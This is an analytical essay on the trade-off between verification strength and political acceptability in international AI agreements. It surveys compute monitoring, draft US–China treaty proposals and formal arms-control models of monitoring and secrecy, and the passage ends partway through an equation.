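# Verification strength and political acceptability in AI agreements

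## What is traded when an AI agreement is made easier to accept

In an AI agreement, states or companies agree to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, or to report what they are doing. Such agreements between rival states are still mostly proposals, although the United States and China held talks on AI in 2026. The proposals range from a duty to notify others of serious accidents to a joint pause in building more capable systems.

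A party that keeps an AI agreement wants evidence that the others are keeping it too. The best evidence comes from the measures that governments and companies dislike most, such as placing inspectors in data centres or letting outsiders read a company's internal records. Negotiators can make an agreement easier to sign by weakening these checks, but this makes undetected cheating more likely. This trade-off raises the questions of which lighter forms of monitoring could win consent where heavier ones fail, how much protection each would give, and whether a light arrangement grows stronger over the years or stays as weak as it began.

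### Why parties check one another, and what they can check

Two countries might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each would gain most by racing in secret while the other holds back, and each knows this about the other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would gain from cooperating betray each other because neither can rely on the other. Cooperation becomes possible when each side can detect a betrayal and respond to it. Companies face a similar pressure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite cases in which leading AI companies fell short of their own safety commitments or rushed out products.

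Poor verification can do harm. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) pointed out that a government that wrongly believes a threat is gone is unlikely to develop other tools against it. A rival that sees it can't be caught also has more reason to cheat.

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting information, such as satellite images, meter readings and a party's own reports. Verification is judging, from that information and any other evidence, whether a party is keeping the agreement. For example, photographing a large new building with heavy cooling equipment is monitoring, while concluding that the building is a secret AI site is verification. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgment at the political level. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service briefing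 for the US Congress, explains that this is because the evidence almost always contains gaps, so political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters.

The things an AI agreement might cover differ greatly in how visible they are. Computing power (compute) is the easiest to watch because it consists mainly of specialised chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), regulators favour it over data or software because large installations draw a great deal of power, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and operations are countable. Data centres, which hold thousands of chips, can be detected by their size, heat and electricity supply. A training run, the computation that produces or improves a model, is harder to see because it is one job among many inside a building. Rules about training runs often use a compute threshold, an amount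 of computation above which some duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. For deployed models, verification means confirming that the version now answering users is the one that passed the tests. Company practices, such as who tests a model before release and what happens after a bad result, leave almost no evidence outside the company.

Much of this verification relies on declarations, which are a party's own reports of its chips, sites, training runs or models. Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that declared activity is what the party claims and confirming that the party has left nothing out. The second is harder. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a capability by displaying it, but no display can prove that it lacks an undeclared facility, meaning a site that the agreement covers but the owner has not reported. Checks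 for hidden activity can therefore give only a probability that none exists.

### Assurance in three numbers

Assurance is the likelihood that a violation of a given size is detected within a given time. A 90 per cent chance of detection means little unless one knows whether it refers to a hundred hidden chips or a hundred thousand, and to a month or a decade. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of proposed mechanisms, takes a facility equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips as detectable, but warns that this number rests on a single analysis and does not mark the smallest facility that outsiders could find.

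Nuclear inspectors have long had to think about time in this way, and AI has no settled equivalent of the measures they use. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the definitions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes. "Conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and "detection time" helps to set how promptly inspections should reveal a diversion.

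If a check has a 0.2 chance each month of catching a violation of a stated size, and each month is independent, its chance of missing the violation six months in a row is 0.8^6, or about 0.26. Its chance of catching the violation is therefore about 0.74 within six months, and about 0.93 within a year. In general, a check with a monthly detection probability p has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^T of detecting the violation within T months.

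Treating monthly checks as independent is a strong assumption, though. Suppose satellites find one hidden site in five at the first look because the other four are underground. Further looks find nothing new, and the probability of detecting a given site is still 0.2 after six months. A monthly detection rate is therefore of little use to a negotiator without an explanation of why the check misses some sites.

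The time available to detect cheating depends on how quickly a cheater could gain from it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a joint pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start of the pause, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to draw level. Two years in, it would need only 5.74 months, because its stock of chips would have kept growing. The check with a 0.2 monthly chance of detecting cheating would catch it before the country drew level with probability 0.93 at the start, but the same check would do so with probability of only about 0.72 two years later. Detection on the last day would be of little use, because the other side also needs a response window, the time between detecting a violation and the point when it is too late to counter it.

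No formula determines how much assurance is enough, so governments call verification adequate when they judge the remaining chance of undetected cheating tolerable. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration instead wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch militarily trivial violations, because it believed that tolerating cheating was politically damaging.

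*The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, considers whether designers should aim for a 90 per cent chance of detection, which would give the verifying side confidence, or 30 per cent, which may be enough to deter cheating. It concludes that the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what a successful violation would gain. A US government list of factors from the period also includes how easily the other side could respond and what political benefit the treaty brings. When a senator asked Defense Secretary Harold Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful", Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The alternative to an imperfectly verifiable agreement is usually no agreement.

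### Ten designs and what each exposes

Intrusiveness covers both how much access a check needs and how much it reveals beyond whether a party is complying. The table lists ten designs, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Design | What it observes | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A party's own account of a serious accident or misuse, after the event | The fact of a failure, in whatever detail the party chooses |
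| Declarations | The chips, sites, training runs or models that a party reports | The size and plans of its AI effort, as the party describes them |
| National technical means: satellites, signals interception and other monitoring that needs no consent from the state under observation | Buildings, heat, power supply, chip imports | Nothing beyond what foreign intelligence could already collect |
| Chip registries and location checks | Who holds each chip and roughly where it is | The whereabouts of computing power, including any in military hands |
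| Off-chip sensors such as power meters | How hard a data centre is working, and for how long | The timing and scale of projects |
| Network taps with recomputation | Traffic between chips, part of which trusted computers rerun to see whether it matches the declared job | Code, data and the model itself, unless these stay sealed inside the trusted computers |
| Embedded evaluators: outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company | Internal models, test results and day-to-day decisions | Trade secrets, unreleased products, internal disputes |
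| Routine inspection | Hardware and records at declared sites, by arrangement | Site layout, equipment and security measures |
| Challenge inspection | Any site that another party finds suspicious, at its demand | Potentially any secret installation, whether or not it has to do with AI |
| Continuous presence | Everything that enters, leaves or changes at a site | The site's working rhythm, its staff and any unrelated work there |

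The order is approximate, because more access does not always mean more exposure. An inspector who visits a hall to count chips may learn less about a company's secrets than an evaluator who reads its internal messages. A party can also combine rows. Baker and colleagues propose layers that back one another up, and they add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. These need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

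Engineering could in principle make it possible to check more without exposing as much. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. A state would submit its code and model there, along with short cryptographic strings recorded earlier in its own data centres to prove that these are the files it actually used. Computers in the neutral data centre would test the files against the rules, and only the verdict would leave the building.

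Nobody has built such a system for AI at the scale of a treaty. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those most needed for treaties were also the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that, until they mature, physical access such as data-centre inspection can often substitute for the missing technology. For some purposes, then, a government that refuses inspectors today has no device to offer instead, and its refusal leaves the other side with less assurance.

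### Who has to agree

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose permission they need. National technical means need no one's permission, inspections need the consent of the state under suspicion, and methods built into chips need the cooperation of the manufacturers. Within a single country, the groups whose consent matters want different things.

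Heads of government have to accept at home whatever verification they demand abroad. In a historical count in the SIPRI chapter, 91 per cent of American verification proposals included some intrusive procedure. Yet William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

Security services worry less about the text of an agreement than about what the other side learns from verification. If chips become part of military power, an adversary could use a full list of their locations to choose targets. The services may also be reluctant to reveal how they know about a violation, even when they are sure of it, because they need to protect their sources.

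Legislators, by contrast, often want more checking. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far an arms control agreement can be verified. A standard that satisfies experts may look absurd in Congress. The SIPRI chapter discusses a proposed halt to making nuclear explosives. The proposal's advocates called it adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production above a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. This standard of assurance is complete because it specifies an amount, a probability and a period, but it equates to enough material for at least 1,000 undetected weapons a year. Brown remarked that a president who defended such a figure would quite likely make the front page of the *New York Times*.

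AI companies fear that verification will expose their models, code and unreleased products. Automated checks trouble them less than human ones because, as Harack and colleagues point out, one can wipe a computer's memory after a test but not an assessor's. Chip makers object to monitoring features inside the chip. A foreign government can trust such a feature only if its experts can scrutinise how the company designs and manufactures the chip, and those are the company's most valuable secrets. Devices outside the chip, such as meters and network taps, avoid this problem for the manufacturer but shift the burden to whoever runs the data centre.

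A concession to one group can lose the support of another. A government that drops inspections to reassure its security services may lose the legislature's support. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, lists feasibility, effectiveness and acceptability to all parties as requirements for verification. Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on feasibility. *How to Catch a GPU* treats verification as a technical matter but concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit it before technical ones do.

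### Strength of the rule and strength of the check

Negotiators who cannot agree on a check can make a concession on the rule instead. A rule's strength is how much dangerous activity would stop if everyone obeyed it, and a check's strength is how much assurance it gives that they do. For example, a duty to declare only the very largest training runs is a weak rule, but it is strongly checked if inspectors are free to examine and recompute those runs. A ban on all training beyond today's level, policed only by satellites, is a strong rule with a weak check.

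The dangers of a weak rule are visible because anyone can read what it permits, but weak verification hides violations and harms whichever party complies.

Some arms control agreements have given up verification, and others have given up scope. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal verification procedure. The great powers accepted it partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, in part because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require. Similarly, the SALT treaties of the 1970s counted missile launchers instead of warheads, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, because satellites could see launchers and Moscow refused the inspections needed to count warheads. The 2002 Moscow Treaty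 was limited in both scope and verification. It capped deployed warheads only for a single day ten years later, with no agreed definition of the warheads and no verification provisions.

Ansari found that the compute thresholds in European and American rules relied on figures the companies reported themselves, which no regulator had an independent technical means of confirming. Even a stronger check might cover only part of a country's computing. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless verification system installed on 80 per cent of a state's chips. A state that wanted to cheat would use the other 20 per cent undetected, but the violation could be no larger than those chips allow. Whether a violation of that size is tolerable depends on the purpose of the rule.

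Parties favour compute limits, as they did the launcher counts, because hardware is easy to count, but the danger lies in what a model can do. Baker and colleagues caution that even perfect proof that a run stayed below some number of operations would not show that the limit addresses the risk. As programmers find ways to get more capability from the same computation, a fixed limit permits more capable models each year, however well inspectors enforce it.

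## What the written proposals ask for and promise

AI agreements between rival states are still mostly proposals, so the fullest accounts of what each level of checking might achieve come from people who have drafted such agreements. Some drafters want strong checks from the first day because they think weak ones would reassure governments without protecting them. Others would begin with whatever rivals can accept now. A separate group of researchers expects technology to make this choice easier by letting each side check more while learning less about the other's secrets.

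A draft agreement shows the reasoning from a danger to a rule, and from the rule to a way to verify compliance, but it cannot show that a government would sign.

### Strong checks first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that beats people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Four of its staff have written an agreement based on this belief. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

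The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, used about three times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need permission. The developer must give the coalition's technical staff access to all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing before it starts. The staff may ask for copies of the model during training and may order a pause if they see worrying abilities.

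These rules work only if nobody trains models on chips that the coalition does not know about. Within 120 days, any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would register the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition's staff certified that they had been destroyed.

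The limit of 16 H100s follows from the agreement's thresholds. Running at half their full speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to complete 10^22 operations, the lower threshold, and two years to complete 10^24, the threshold for an outright ban. A cheat with one cluster just under the limit could therefore pass only the lower threshold quickly.

Better software would invalidate this calculation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now a training run of about 10^23 operations would match what 10^24 achieves today, and 16 chips could finish it in 81 days. After four years, the same chips could match it in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or the checks less reliable. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence work,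 whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

The team considered lighter checks and rejected them. Letting owners volunteer their chips for monitoring would be easier politically, but Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was holding chips back. Tracking only newly made chips would leave out the existing stock. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Remote checks through a chip's own software fail if the owner declines to install the update and nobody knows where the chip is.

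Even the strong version is much more reliable against large violations than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 is far below anything outsiders could spot, so enforcing it depends on sales records, police work and informants inside the country. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not be enough if a government sabotages the search on its own territory, and they propose challenge inspections to fill the gap. As drafted, though, a council of the United States and China must approve those inspections by consensus, so on a plain reading either government could block an inspection of itself.

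They also concede that a breakaway state would need less time if the chips still existed. Scrapping the chips and the factories might stretch that time to a decade or more, but it would also end the use of today's AI. Although an authoritarian government could use the powers to track chips and researchers, they argue that the unregulated path carries a greater risk of concentrated power.

"Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, relies on similar checks for a different purpose. According to the project's *AI 2040*, the plan would let AI advance under joint American and Chinese control and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the mechanism. Auditors from both countries would watch the chip factories and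 trace existing chips through customer records. The chips would go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other side could inspect. The two governments would together raise a shared limit on AI capability, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds while AIs at that level worked on safety.

Plan A estimates that the search, which nobody has carried out, would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country owned computing power equal to two million H100s and hid 1.5 per cent of it, it would have the equivalent of 30,000 H100s in secret. Working together at the speed MIRI assumes, these chips would pass 10^24 operations in a little over nine hours, breaking MIRI's rule before anyone could react. Plan A tolerates a gap of this proportion because it calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn the hidden chips into a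 decisive advantage.

Plan A would also require more openness about ideas than the MIRI draft does, because it would make frontier AI research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. Companies would lose many of their trade secrets.

The Plan A team expects the deal to decay. Arms control treaties have lapsed, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would in time let small hidden sites train dangerous models, so Alexander's account gives the two governments a decade or two to achieve what they want from the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that no government could secretly enlist the 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers that a covert project would need. But ordinary computers could become a problem if production of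 consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level. In that case, the team would consider tradable limits on production, or a redesign that made consumer chips useless for training. The day after the release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that the team was still very uncertain about the best strategy.

Thomas Larsen has since helped design a lighter scheme, this one for companies, and he does not trust its basic version either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every hour of chip time and sort it by purpose, such as serving customers, safety work or research that makes models more capable. Every two weeks the company would publish the share used for each purpose, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company that is pacing itself cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of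 its computing.

The company would disclose descriptions of, say, 30 projects drawn at random, weighted by computing time, from the work it classes as harmless. If a tenth of that computing were really capability research, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 0.96. If the disguised share were 2 per cent, it would be only about 0.45. Even if a disguised project were drawn, readers would see the company's own description of it. Dean and Larsen list other weaknesses, including computing that a company rents elsewhere, executives who lie and staff who misclassify work without meaning to deceive. They conclude that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

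The same doubt applies between states. The post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the number of operations that went into a model or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to rule out covert development. A government that checked only totals could receive accurate figures and still not know what the other side was building.

### Beginning with what rivals can accept

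*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) asks for a much looser rule. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines the United States and China continuing to compete while each wants warning of what the other is doing. Training runs could be of any size, but each country would declare those above an agreed size in advance and could carry them out only if the other was able to monitor them. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of big computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the evidence pointed to a violation.

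Looser rules can require more intrusive checks. The same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, so a monitor checking whether a run broke the rules may ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that a rival could use the answers to learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. By contrast, a monitor could confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about its work.

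The agreement should catch a large undeclared run on chips that it covers. It would struggle with a run shared by several companies or countries, because somebody would have to find the pieces and add them up. It would miss gains from better algorithms that kept a run under the threshold, and gains from letting a finished model reason for longer. Daley writes that monitors get no warning if they discover a run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it.

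Daley says the bargain requires that both governments expect development to continue, that neither believes a small lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and that the losses from an emergency scramble to catch up exceed what a government could gain by hiding. If a lead in AI can be decisive, the country in front has no reason to join. Daley assumes that a range of acceptable terms exists and does not try to prove it.

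*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, is more exploratory still. Its twelve authors, several of them Chinese, turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check, then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The other proposals contain something like each of these. MIRI's resident inspectors provide oversight, cryptographic records can prove a claim without exposing the underlying data, and the neutral data centre described by Harack and colleagues is shared infrastructure. How much a party would reveal, and how much cheating would be detected, depends on which mechanisms the two countries chose for each claim. The authors concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more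 research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's main argument is that familiar problems of verification make one another worse when the subject is AI. The loop runs as follows:

1. A government fears what a rival could infer from its compliance data, perhaps years later with better AI, so it restricts the data.
2. The rival, with less to go on, becomes less sure that the government is complying.
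3. Better analysis wins back some certainty, but it also lets the rival infer more from whatever it receives. The government therefore judges each new request by the worst case.
4. Legislators, security agencies and other domestic players whose assent the agreement needs point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of verification.
5. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, and this strengthens the fear of spying that began the cycle.

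A technically better monitor can make agreement harder. For example, a rival could combine a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use with satellite images, power data and job advertisements to work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

Historical cases support parts of the loop. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley reads both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable, since no seismologist could have derived either. Opponents of a complete ban later emphasized "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a large hollow. The effect was real, but how well it would work in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions that favoured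 the evader.

Rivals caught in the loop can still leave it by agreeing on less, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban and the SALT treaties did. The loop therefore threatens ambitious agreements more than modest ones. Verification standards also sometimes rise for reasons other than restricted data. The Reagan administration insisted on "effective" verification for political reasons, and it could have kept insisting no matter how much data Moscow supplied.

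How far the loop runs also depends on the ratio, r, between the size of each demand for access and the one before it. If r is 0.5, the demands add up to about twice the first one, and a negotiator could offer that much at the start. If r is 0.9, they add up to about ten times the first, and if r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Nobody has measured r for AI. Daley's argument makes it plausible that r is higher for AI than for missile silos, because silos are separate from ordinary industry and data centres are not, but it does not establish that r is 1 or more.

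Daley's remedies amount to lowering r. One is "filterability", which means that monitors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can verify what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would hold up against a hostile state. The other remedy is to test claims about evasion before negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication, so that opponents find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal comes close. A group of scientific experts did similar work for the nuclear test ban, which took two decades. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it.

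### What better technology could change

Researchers who put technology first treat much of the trade-off between assurance and secrecy as an engineering problem. Harack and colleagues found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need heavy investment in new equipment. In China, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or its data. The article appears on a Tsinghua University website and is one scholar's view, not Beijing's position. The post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by a developer of verification tools, recommends that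 the parties define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and keep everything else confidential, including customer data and unrelated infrastructure details.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for overseeing AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One consists of security features inside the chips, two are separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 0.3 chance of catching a violation within a year (a number chosen only for illustration), six independent layers would catch it with probability 1 − 0.7^6, or 0.88. If a cheat used undeclared chips with no monitoring devices and disabled their security features, only the three human layers would remain, and the probability would fall to 0.66. Redundancy helps most at declared sites, where a single failure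 is least likely to prevent detection. Baker and colleagues warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and that the system needs safeguards against abuse.

The proposals differ widely in what they need before they can work.

| Proposal | What has to exist | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors with continuing access to chips; later, tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips to reduce visits | 120 days for the first stage; two to five years to develop the on-chip features, then one to two more to retrofit old chips |
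| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | A traced chip stock, whitesites, and tools that show each side what the other's chips are doing | One to two years for the tools |
| Dean and Larsen | Company logs of all chip time, and an outside auditor | Companies could start with their safety frameworks under California's SB 53 law |
| Daley | Tamper-evident records, a joint secretariat, and tests of what each monitor leaks | No date; unofficial joint testing could come before an agreement |
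| Shih and colleagues | Research on mechanisms that both countries trust | No date |
| Harack and colleagues | New equipment in data centres for the more demanding rules | A few years, with serious effort, for rules on data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, many of them unbuilt | No date; needs significant progress in research |

Until better verification tools exist, the rules that states can check most easily are the harshest. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, reasons that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on by confirming that the chips were running only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*,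 explains that such checks could support a complete pause on training, and that verifying agreed limits on training is harder but would let some of it continue. The AI Futures Project wants to start with inference and add verified training later. Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference alone. Under either approach, better technology would allow a more permissive rule with the same confidence in compliance, which may matter more to a reluctant government than a less intrusive inspection.

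Chips that enforce rules themselves would remove much of the need for visits and for government-run sites. *5 Plan A scenarios* describes this as a large advantage but notes that an owner with physical access to a chip may be able to disable the controls. It adds that existing chips lack the controls, so governments might still have to collect those chips, as Plan A proposes.

### Objections and replies

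Those who would start small say nobody will sign the strong agreements. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing, but argue that leaders who believed there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would demand the checks in these agreements. They also offer a staged path that begins with confidence-building and transparency, and its first steps would look much like Daley's declarations. Their reply depends on a prediction about how frightened leaders would behave, which a draft text cannot test. It also assumes that the early stages would lead to the later ones.

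Supporters of strong checks reply to Daley that an agreement becomes harder to verify while governments spend time on modest steps. Companies spread more chips around the world, algorithms improve, and governments may build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, an agreement has to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Daley answers that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Two governments that refuse any limit may still gain from knowing what each other is training, because a surprise would then do less harm. The disagreement depends on whether a warning would change what either government does next, and Daley accepts that a regime without agreed consequences might detect a breakout only when it is too late.

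Technology-first researchers object that strong agreements ask too much while verification tools are crude. They argue that a treaty closing data centres demands far more of countries than one that lets the centres run under supervision, so better tools would make countries more likely to sign. MIRI replies that resident inspectors can do the work now, and that if countries wait two to five years, more efficient training methods will make the thresholds less effective. It adds that chip features are of little use while the chips' locations are unknown. Baker and colleagues can answer that their human verification layers do not depend on chips, although those layers would then be the only safeguard against an undeclared site.

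Supporters of strong checks also disagree about how to handle algorithmic research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that Plan A lets researchers keep publishing, so somebody may find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, where data-centre checks would miss it. The project replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would keep a deal stable if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. The MIRI draft bans the research itself, which makes such a discovery less likely but requires governments to monitor scientists as well as hardware.

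Daley objects to putting technology first because a device can limit what it discloses but cannot settle how much doubt Washington or Beijing should accept, or who rules on ambiguous evidence. Developers can answer that narrow claims at least reduce the number of disputes. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* attributes the belief in an inevitable arms race partly to the lack of robust verification, but the post also reports no clear consensus on how much ready-made, well-tested tools would change what governments decide.

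## Formal models of monitoring and secrecy

The drafters disagree partly about quantities they seldom write down, such as how much a cheat could gain, how much an agreement saves both sides, and how much a rival learns while checking. Two formal models represent these quantities as variables and work out how they interact. The first, from political science, shows how monitoring can make an agreement unsafe for the state being monitored. The second, Gan's model of a joint pause in AI development, also works out how long both countries would find it worthwhile to maintain enough monitoring to deter cheating. Nobody has measured the inputs of either model for AI, so the models are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting dates or probabilities.

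### One state may arm while another watches

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, since two states that can foresee the result of an arms race could settle on it in advance and save the money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state that complies can prove it by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying, and that their government may exploit the additional information. They test this explanation on Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War.

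In the model, two states bargain over something worth 1 in each period. One, the arming state, can secretly invest in new weapons. The other, the watcher, can respond with a costly action, such as sanctions, sabotage, war or an arms race. The arming state also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, the watcher can rely only on national technical means and spies.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests. It gains nothing by hiding the investment, which the watcher expects anyway, but openness would weaken it in a conflict. Under a deal, it promises not to invest and the watcher makes more generous offers in return. A deal with no cooperative monitoring can hold if and only if

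δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where:

- δ is the discount factor, or what a payoff of 1 next period is worth now
- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the new weapons
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects one period of investment
- k is what that investment costs the arming state
- W is what a conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the new weapons
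- V is what the arming state would get if the deal collapsed
- S is the surplus, meaning everything the two states have to divide over time, less what they would get between them if the deal collapsed

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward a cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The arming state loses the reward if its investment succeeds, because the new weapons then become public. It also loses the reward if the investment fails but the watcher detects the attempt.

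Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 1. The states then have a total of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, to divide, so a surplus of 1 means the deal saves them a twentieth of the total. If W − V, the prize for successful cheating, is 5, the right side is 0.375 and the watcher must have about a 0.33 probability of detecting cheating in each period. If the prize is 10, the right side is 0.85 and the probability must be about 0.88. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum probability the transparency requirement. It is lower when a rule lets each side keep some of the restricted capability. In their example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero because cheating would change the balance of power less.

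The required detection probability also depends on what would happen without a deal. A surplus of 1 fits a case where the two states would otherwise fight or race. If the watcher would tolerate the arming instead, the deal saves only the cost of the weapons programme, which is about 0.69 at these values. With a prize of 5, the watcher would then need a detection probability of about 0.52.

If the prize is above about 11, even certain detection does not deter cheating, because the cheat has one chance in ten of succeeding before the watcher can react. Coe and Vaynman avoid this by assuming that periods are short. Suppose the watcher could look and respond ten times as often, with the cost and the chance of success spread over the shorter periods. For a prize of 10, it would then need only about a 0.085 probability of detecting cheating in each short period, or 0.59 over all ten, down from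 0.88. A quick response can therefore make up for a weaker check.

In an AI agreement between rivals, each state would both monitor and be monitored. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, so the surplus has to deter both from cheating. If two identical states share the same total surplus of 1 and the prize is 5, each must detect the other's cheating with a probability of about 0.77, compared with 0.33 when only one state can arm. With a surplus of 2, a probability of 0.33 would be enough again, so mutual restraint has to save much more than one-sided restraint for the same monitoring to work.

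### Why opening up can fail

If national technical means cannot meet the transparency requirement, the arming state can admit inspectors, which raises the detection probability from τ to τₒ. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some imperfect level of openness would always support a deal, however valuable the prize, as long as periods were short. This guarantee can fail when inspectors also learn things that would help their government in a conflict, such as where a site is weakest or how good the other weapons nearby are.

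A deal with monitoring then has to meet two conditions:

δ[λ + τₒ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

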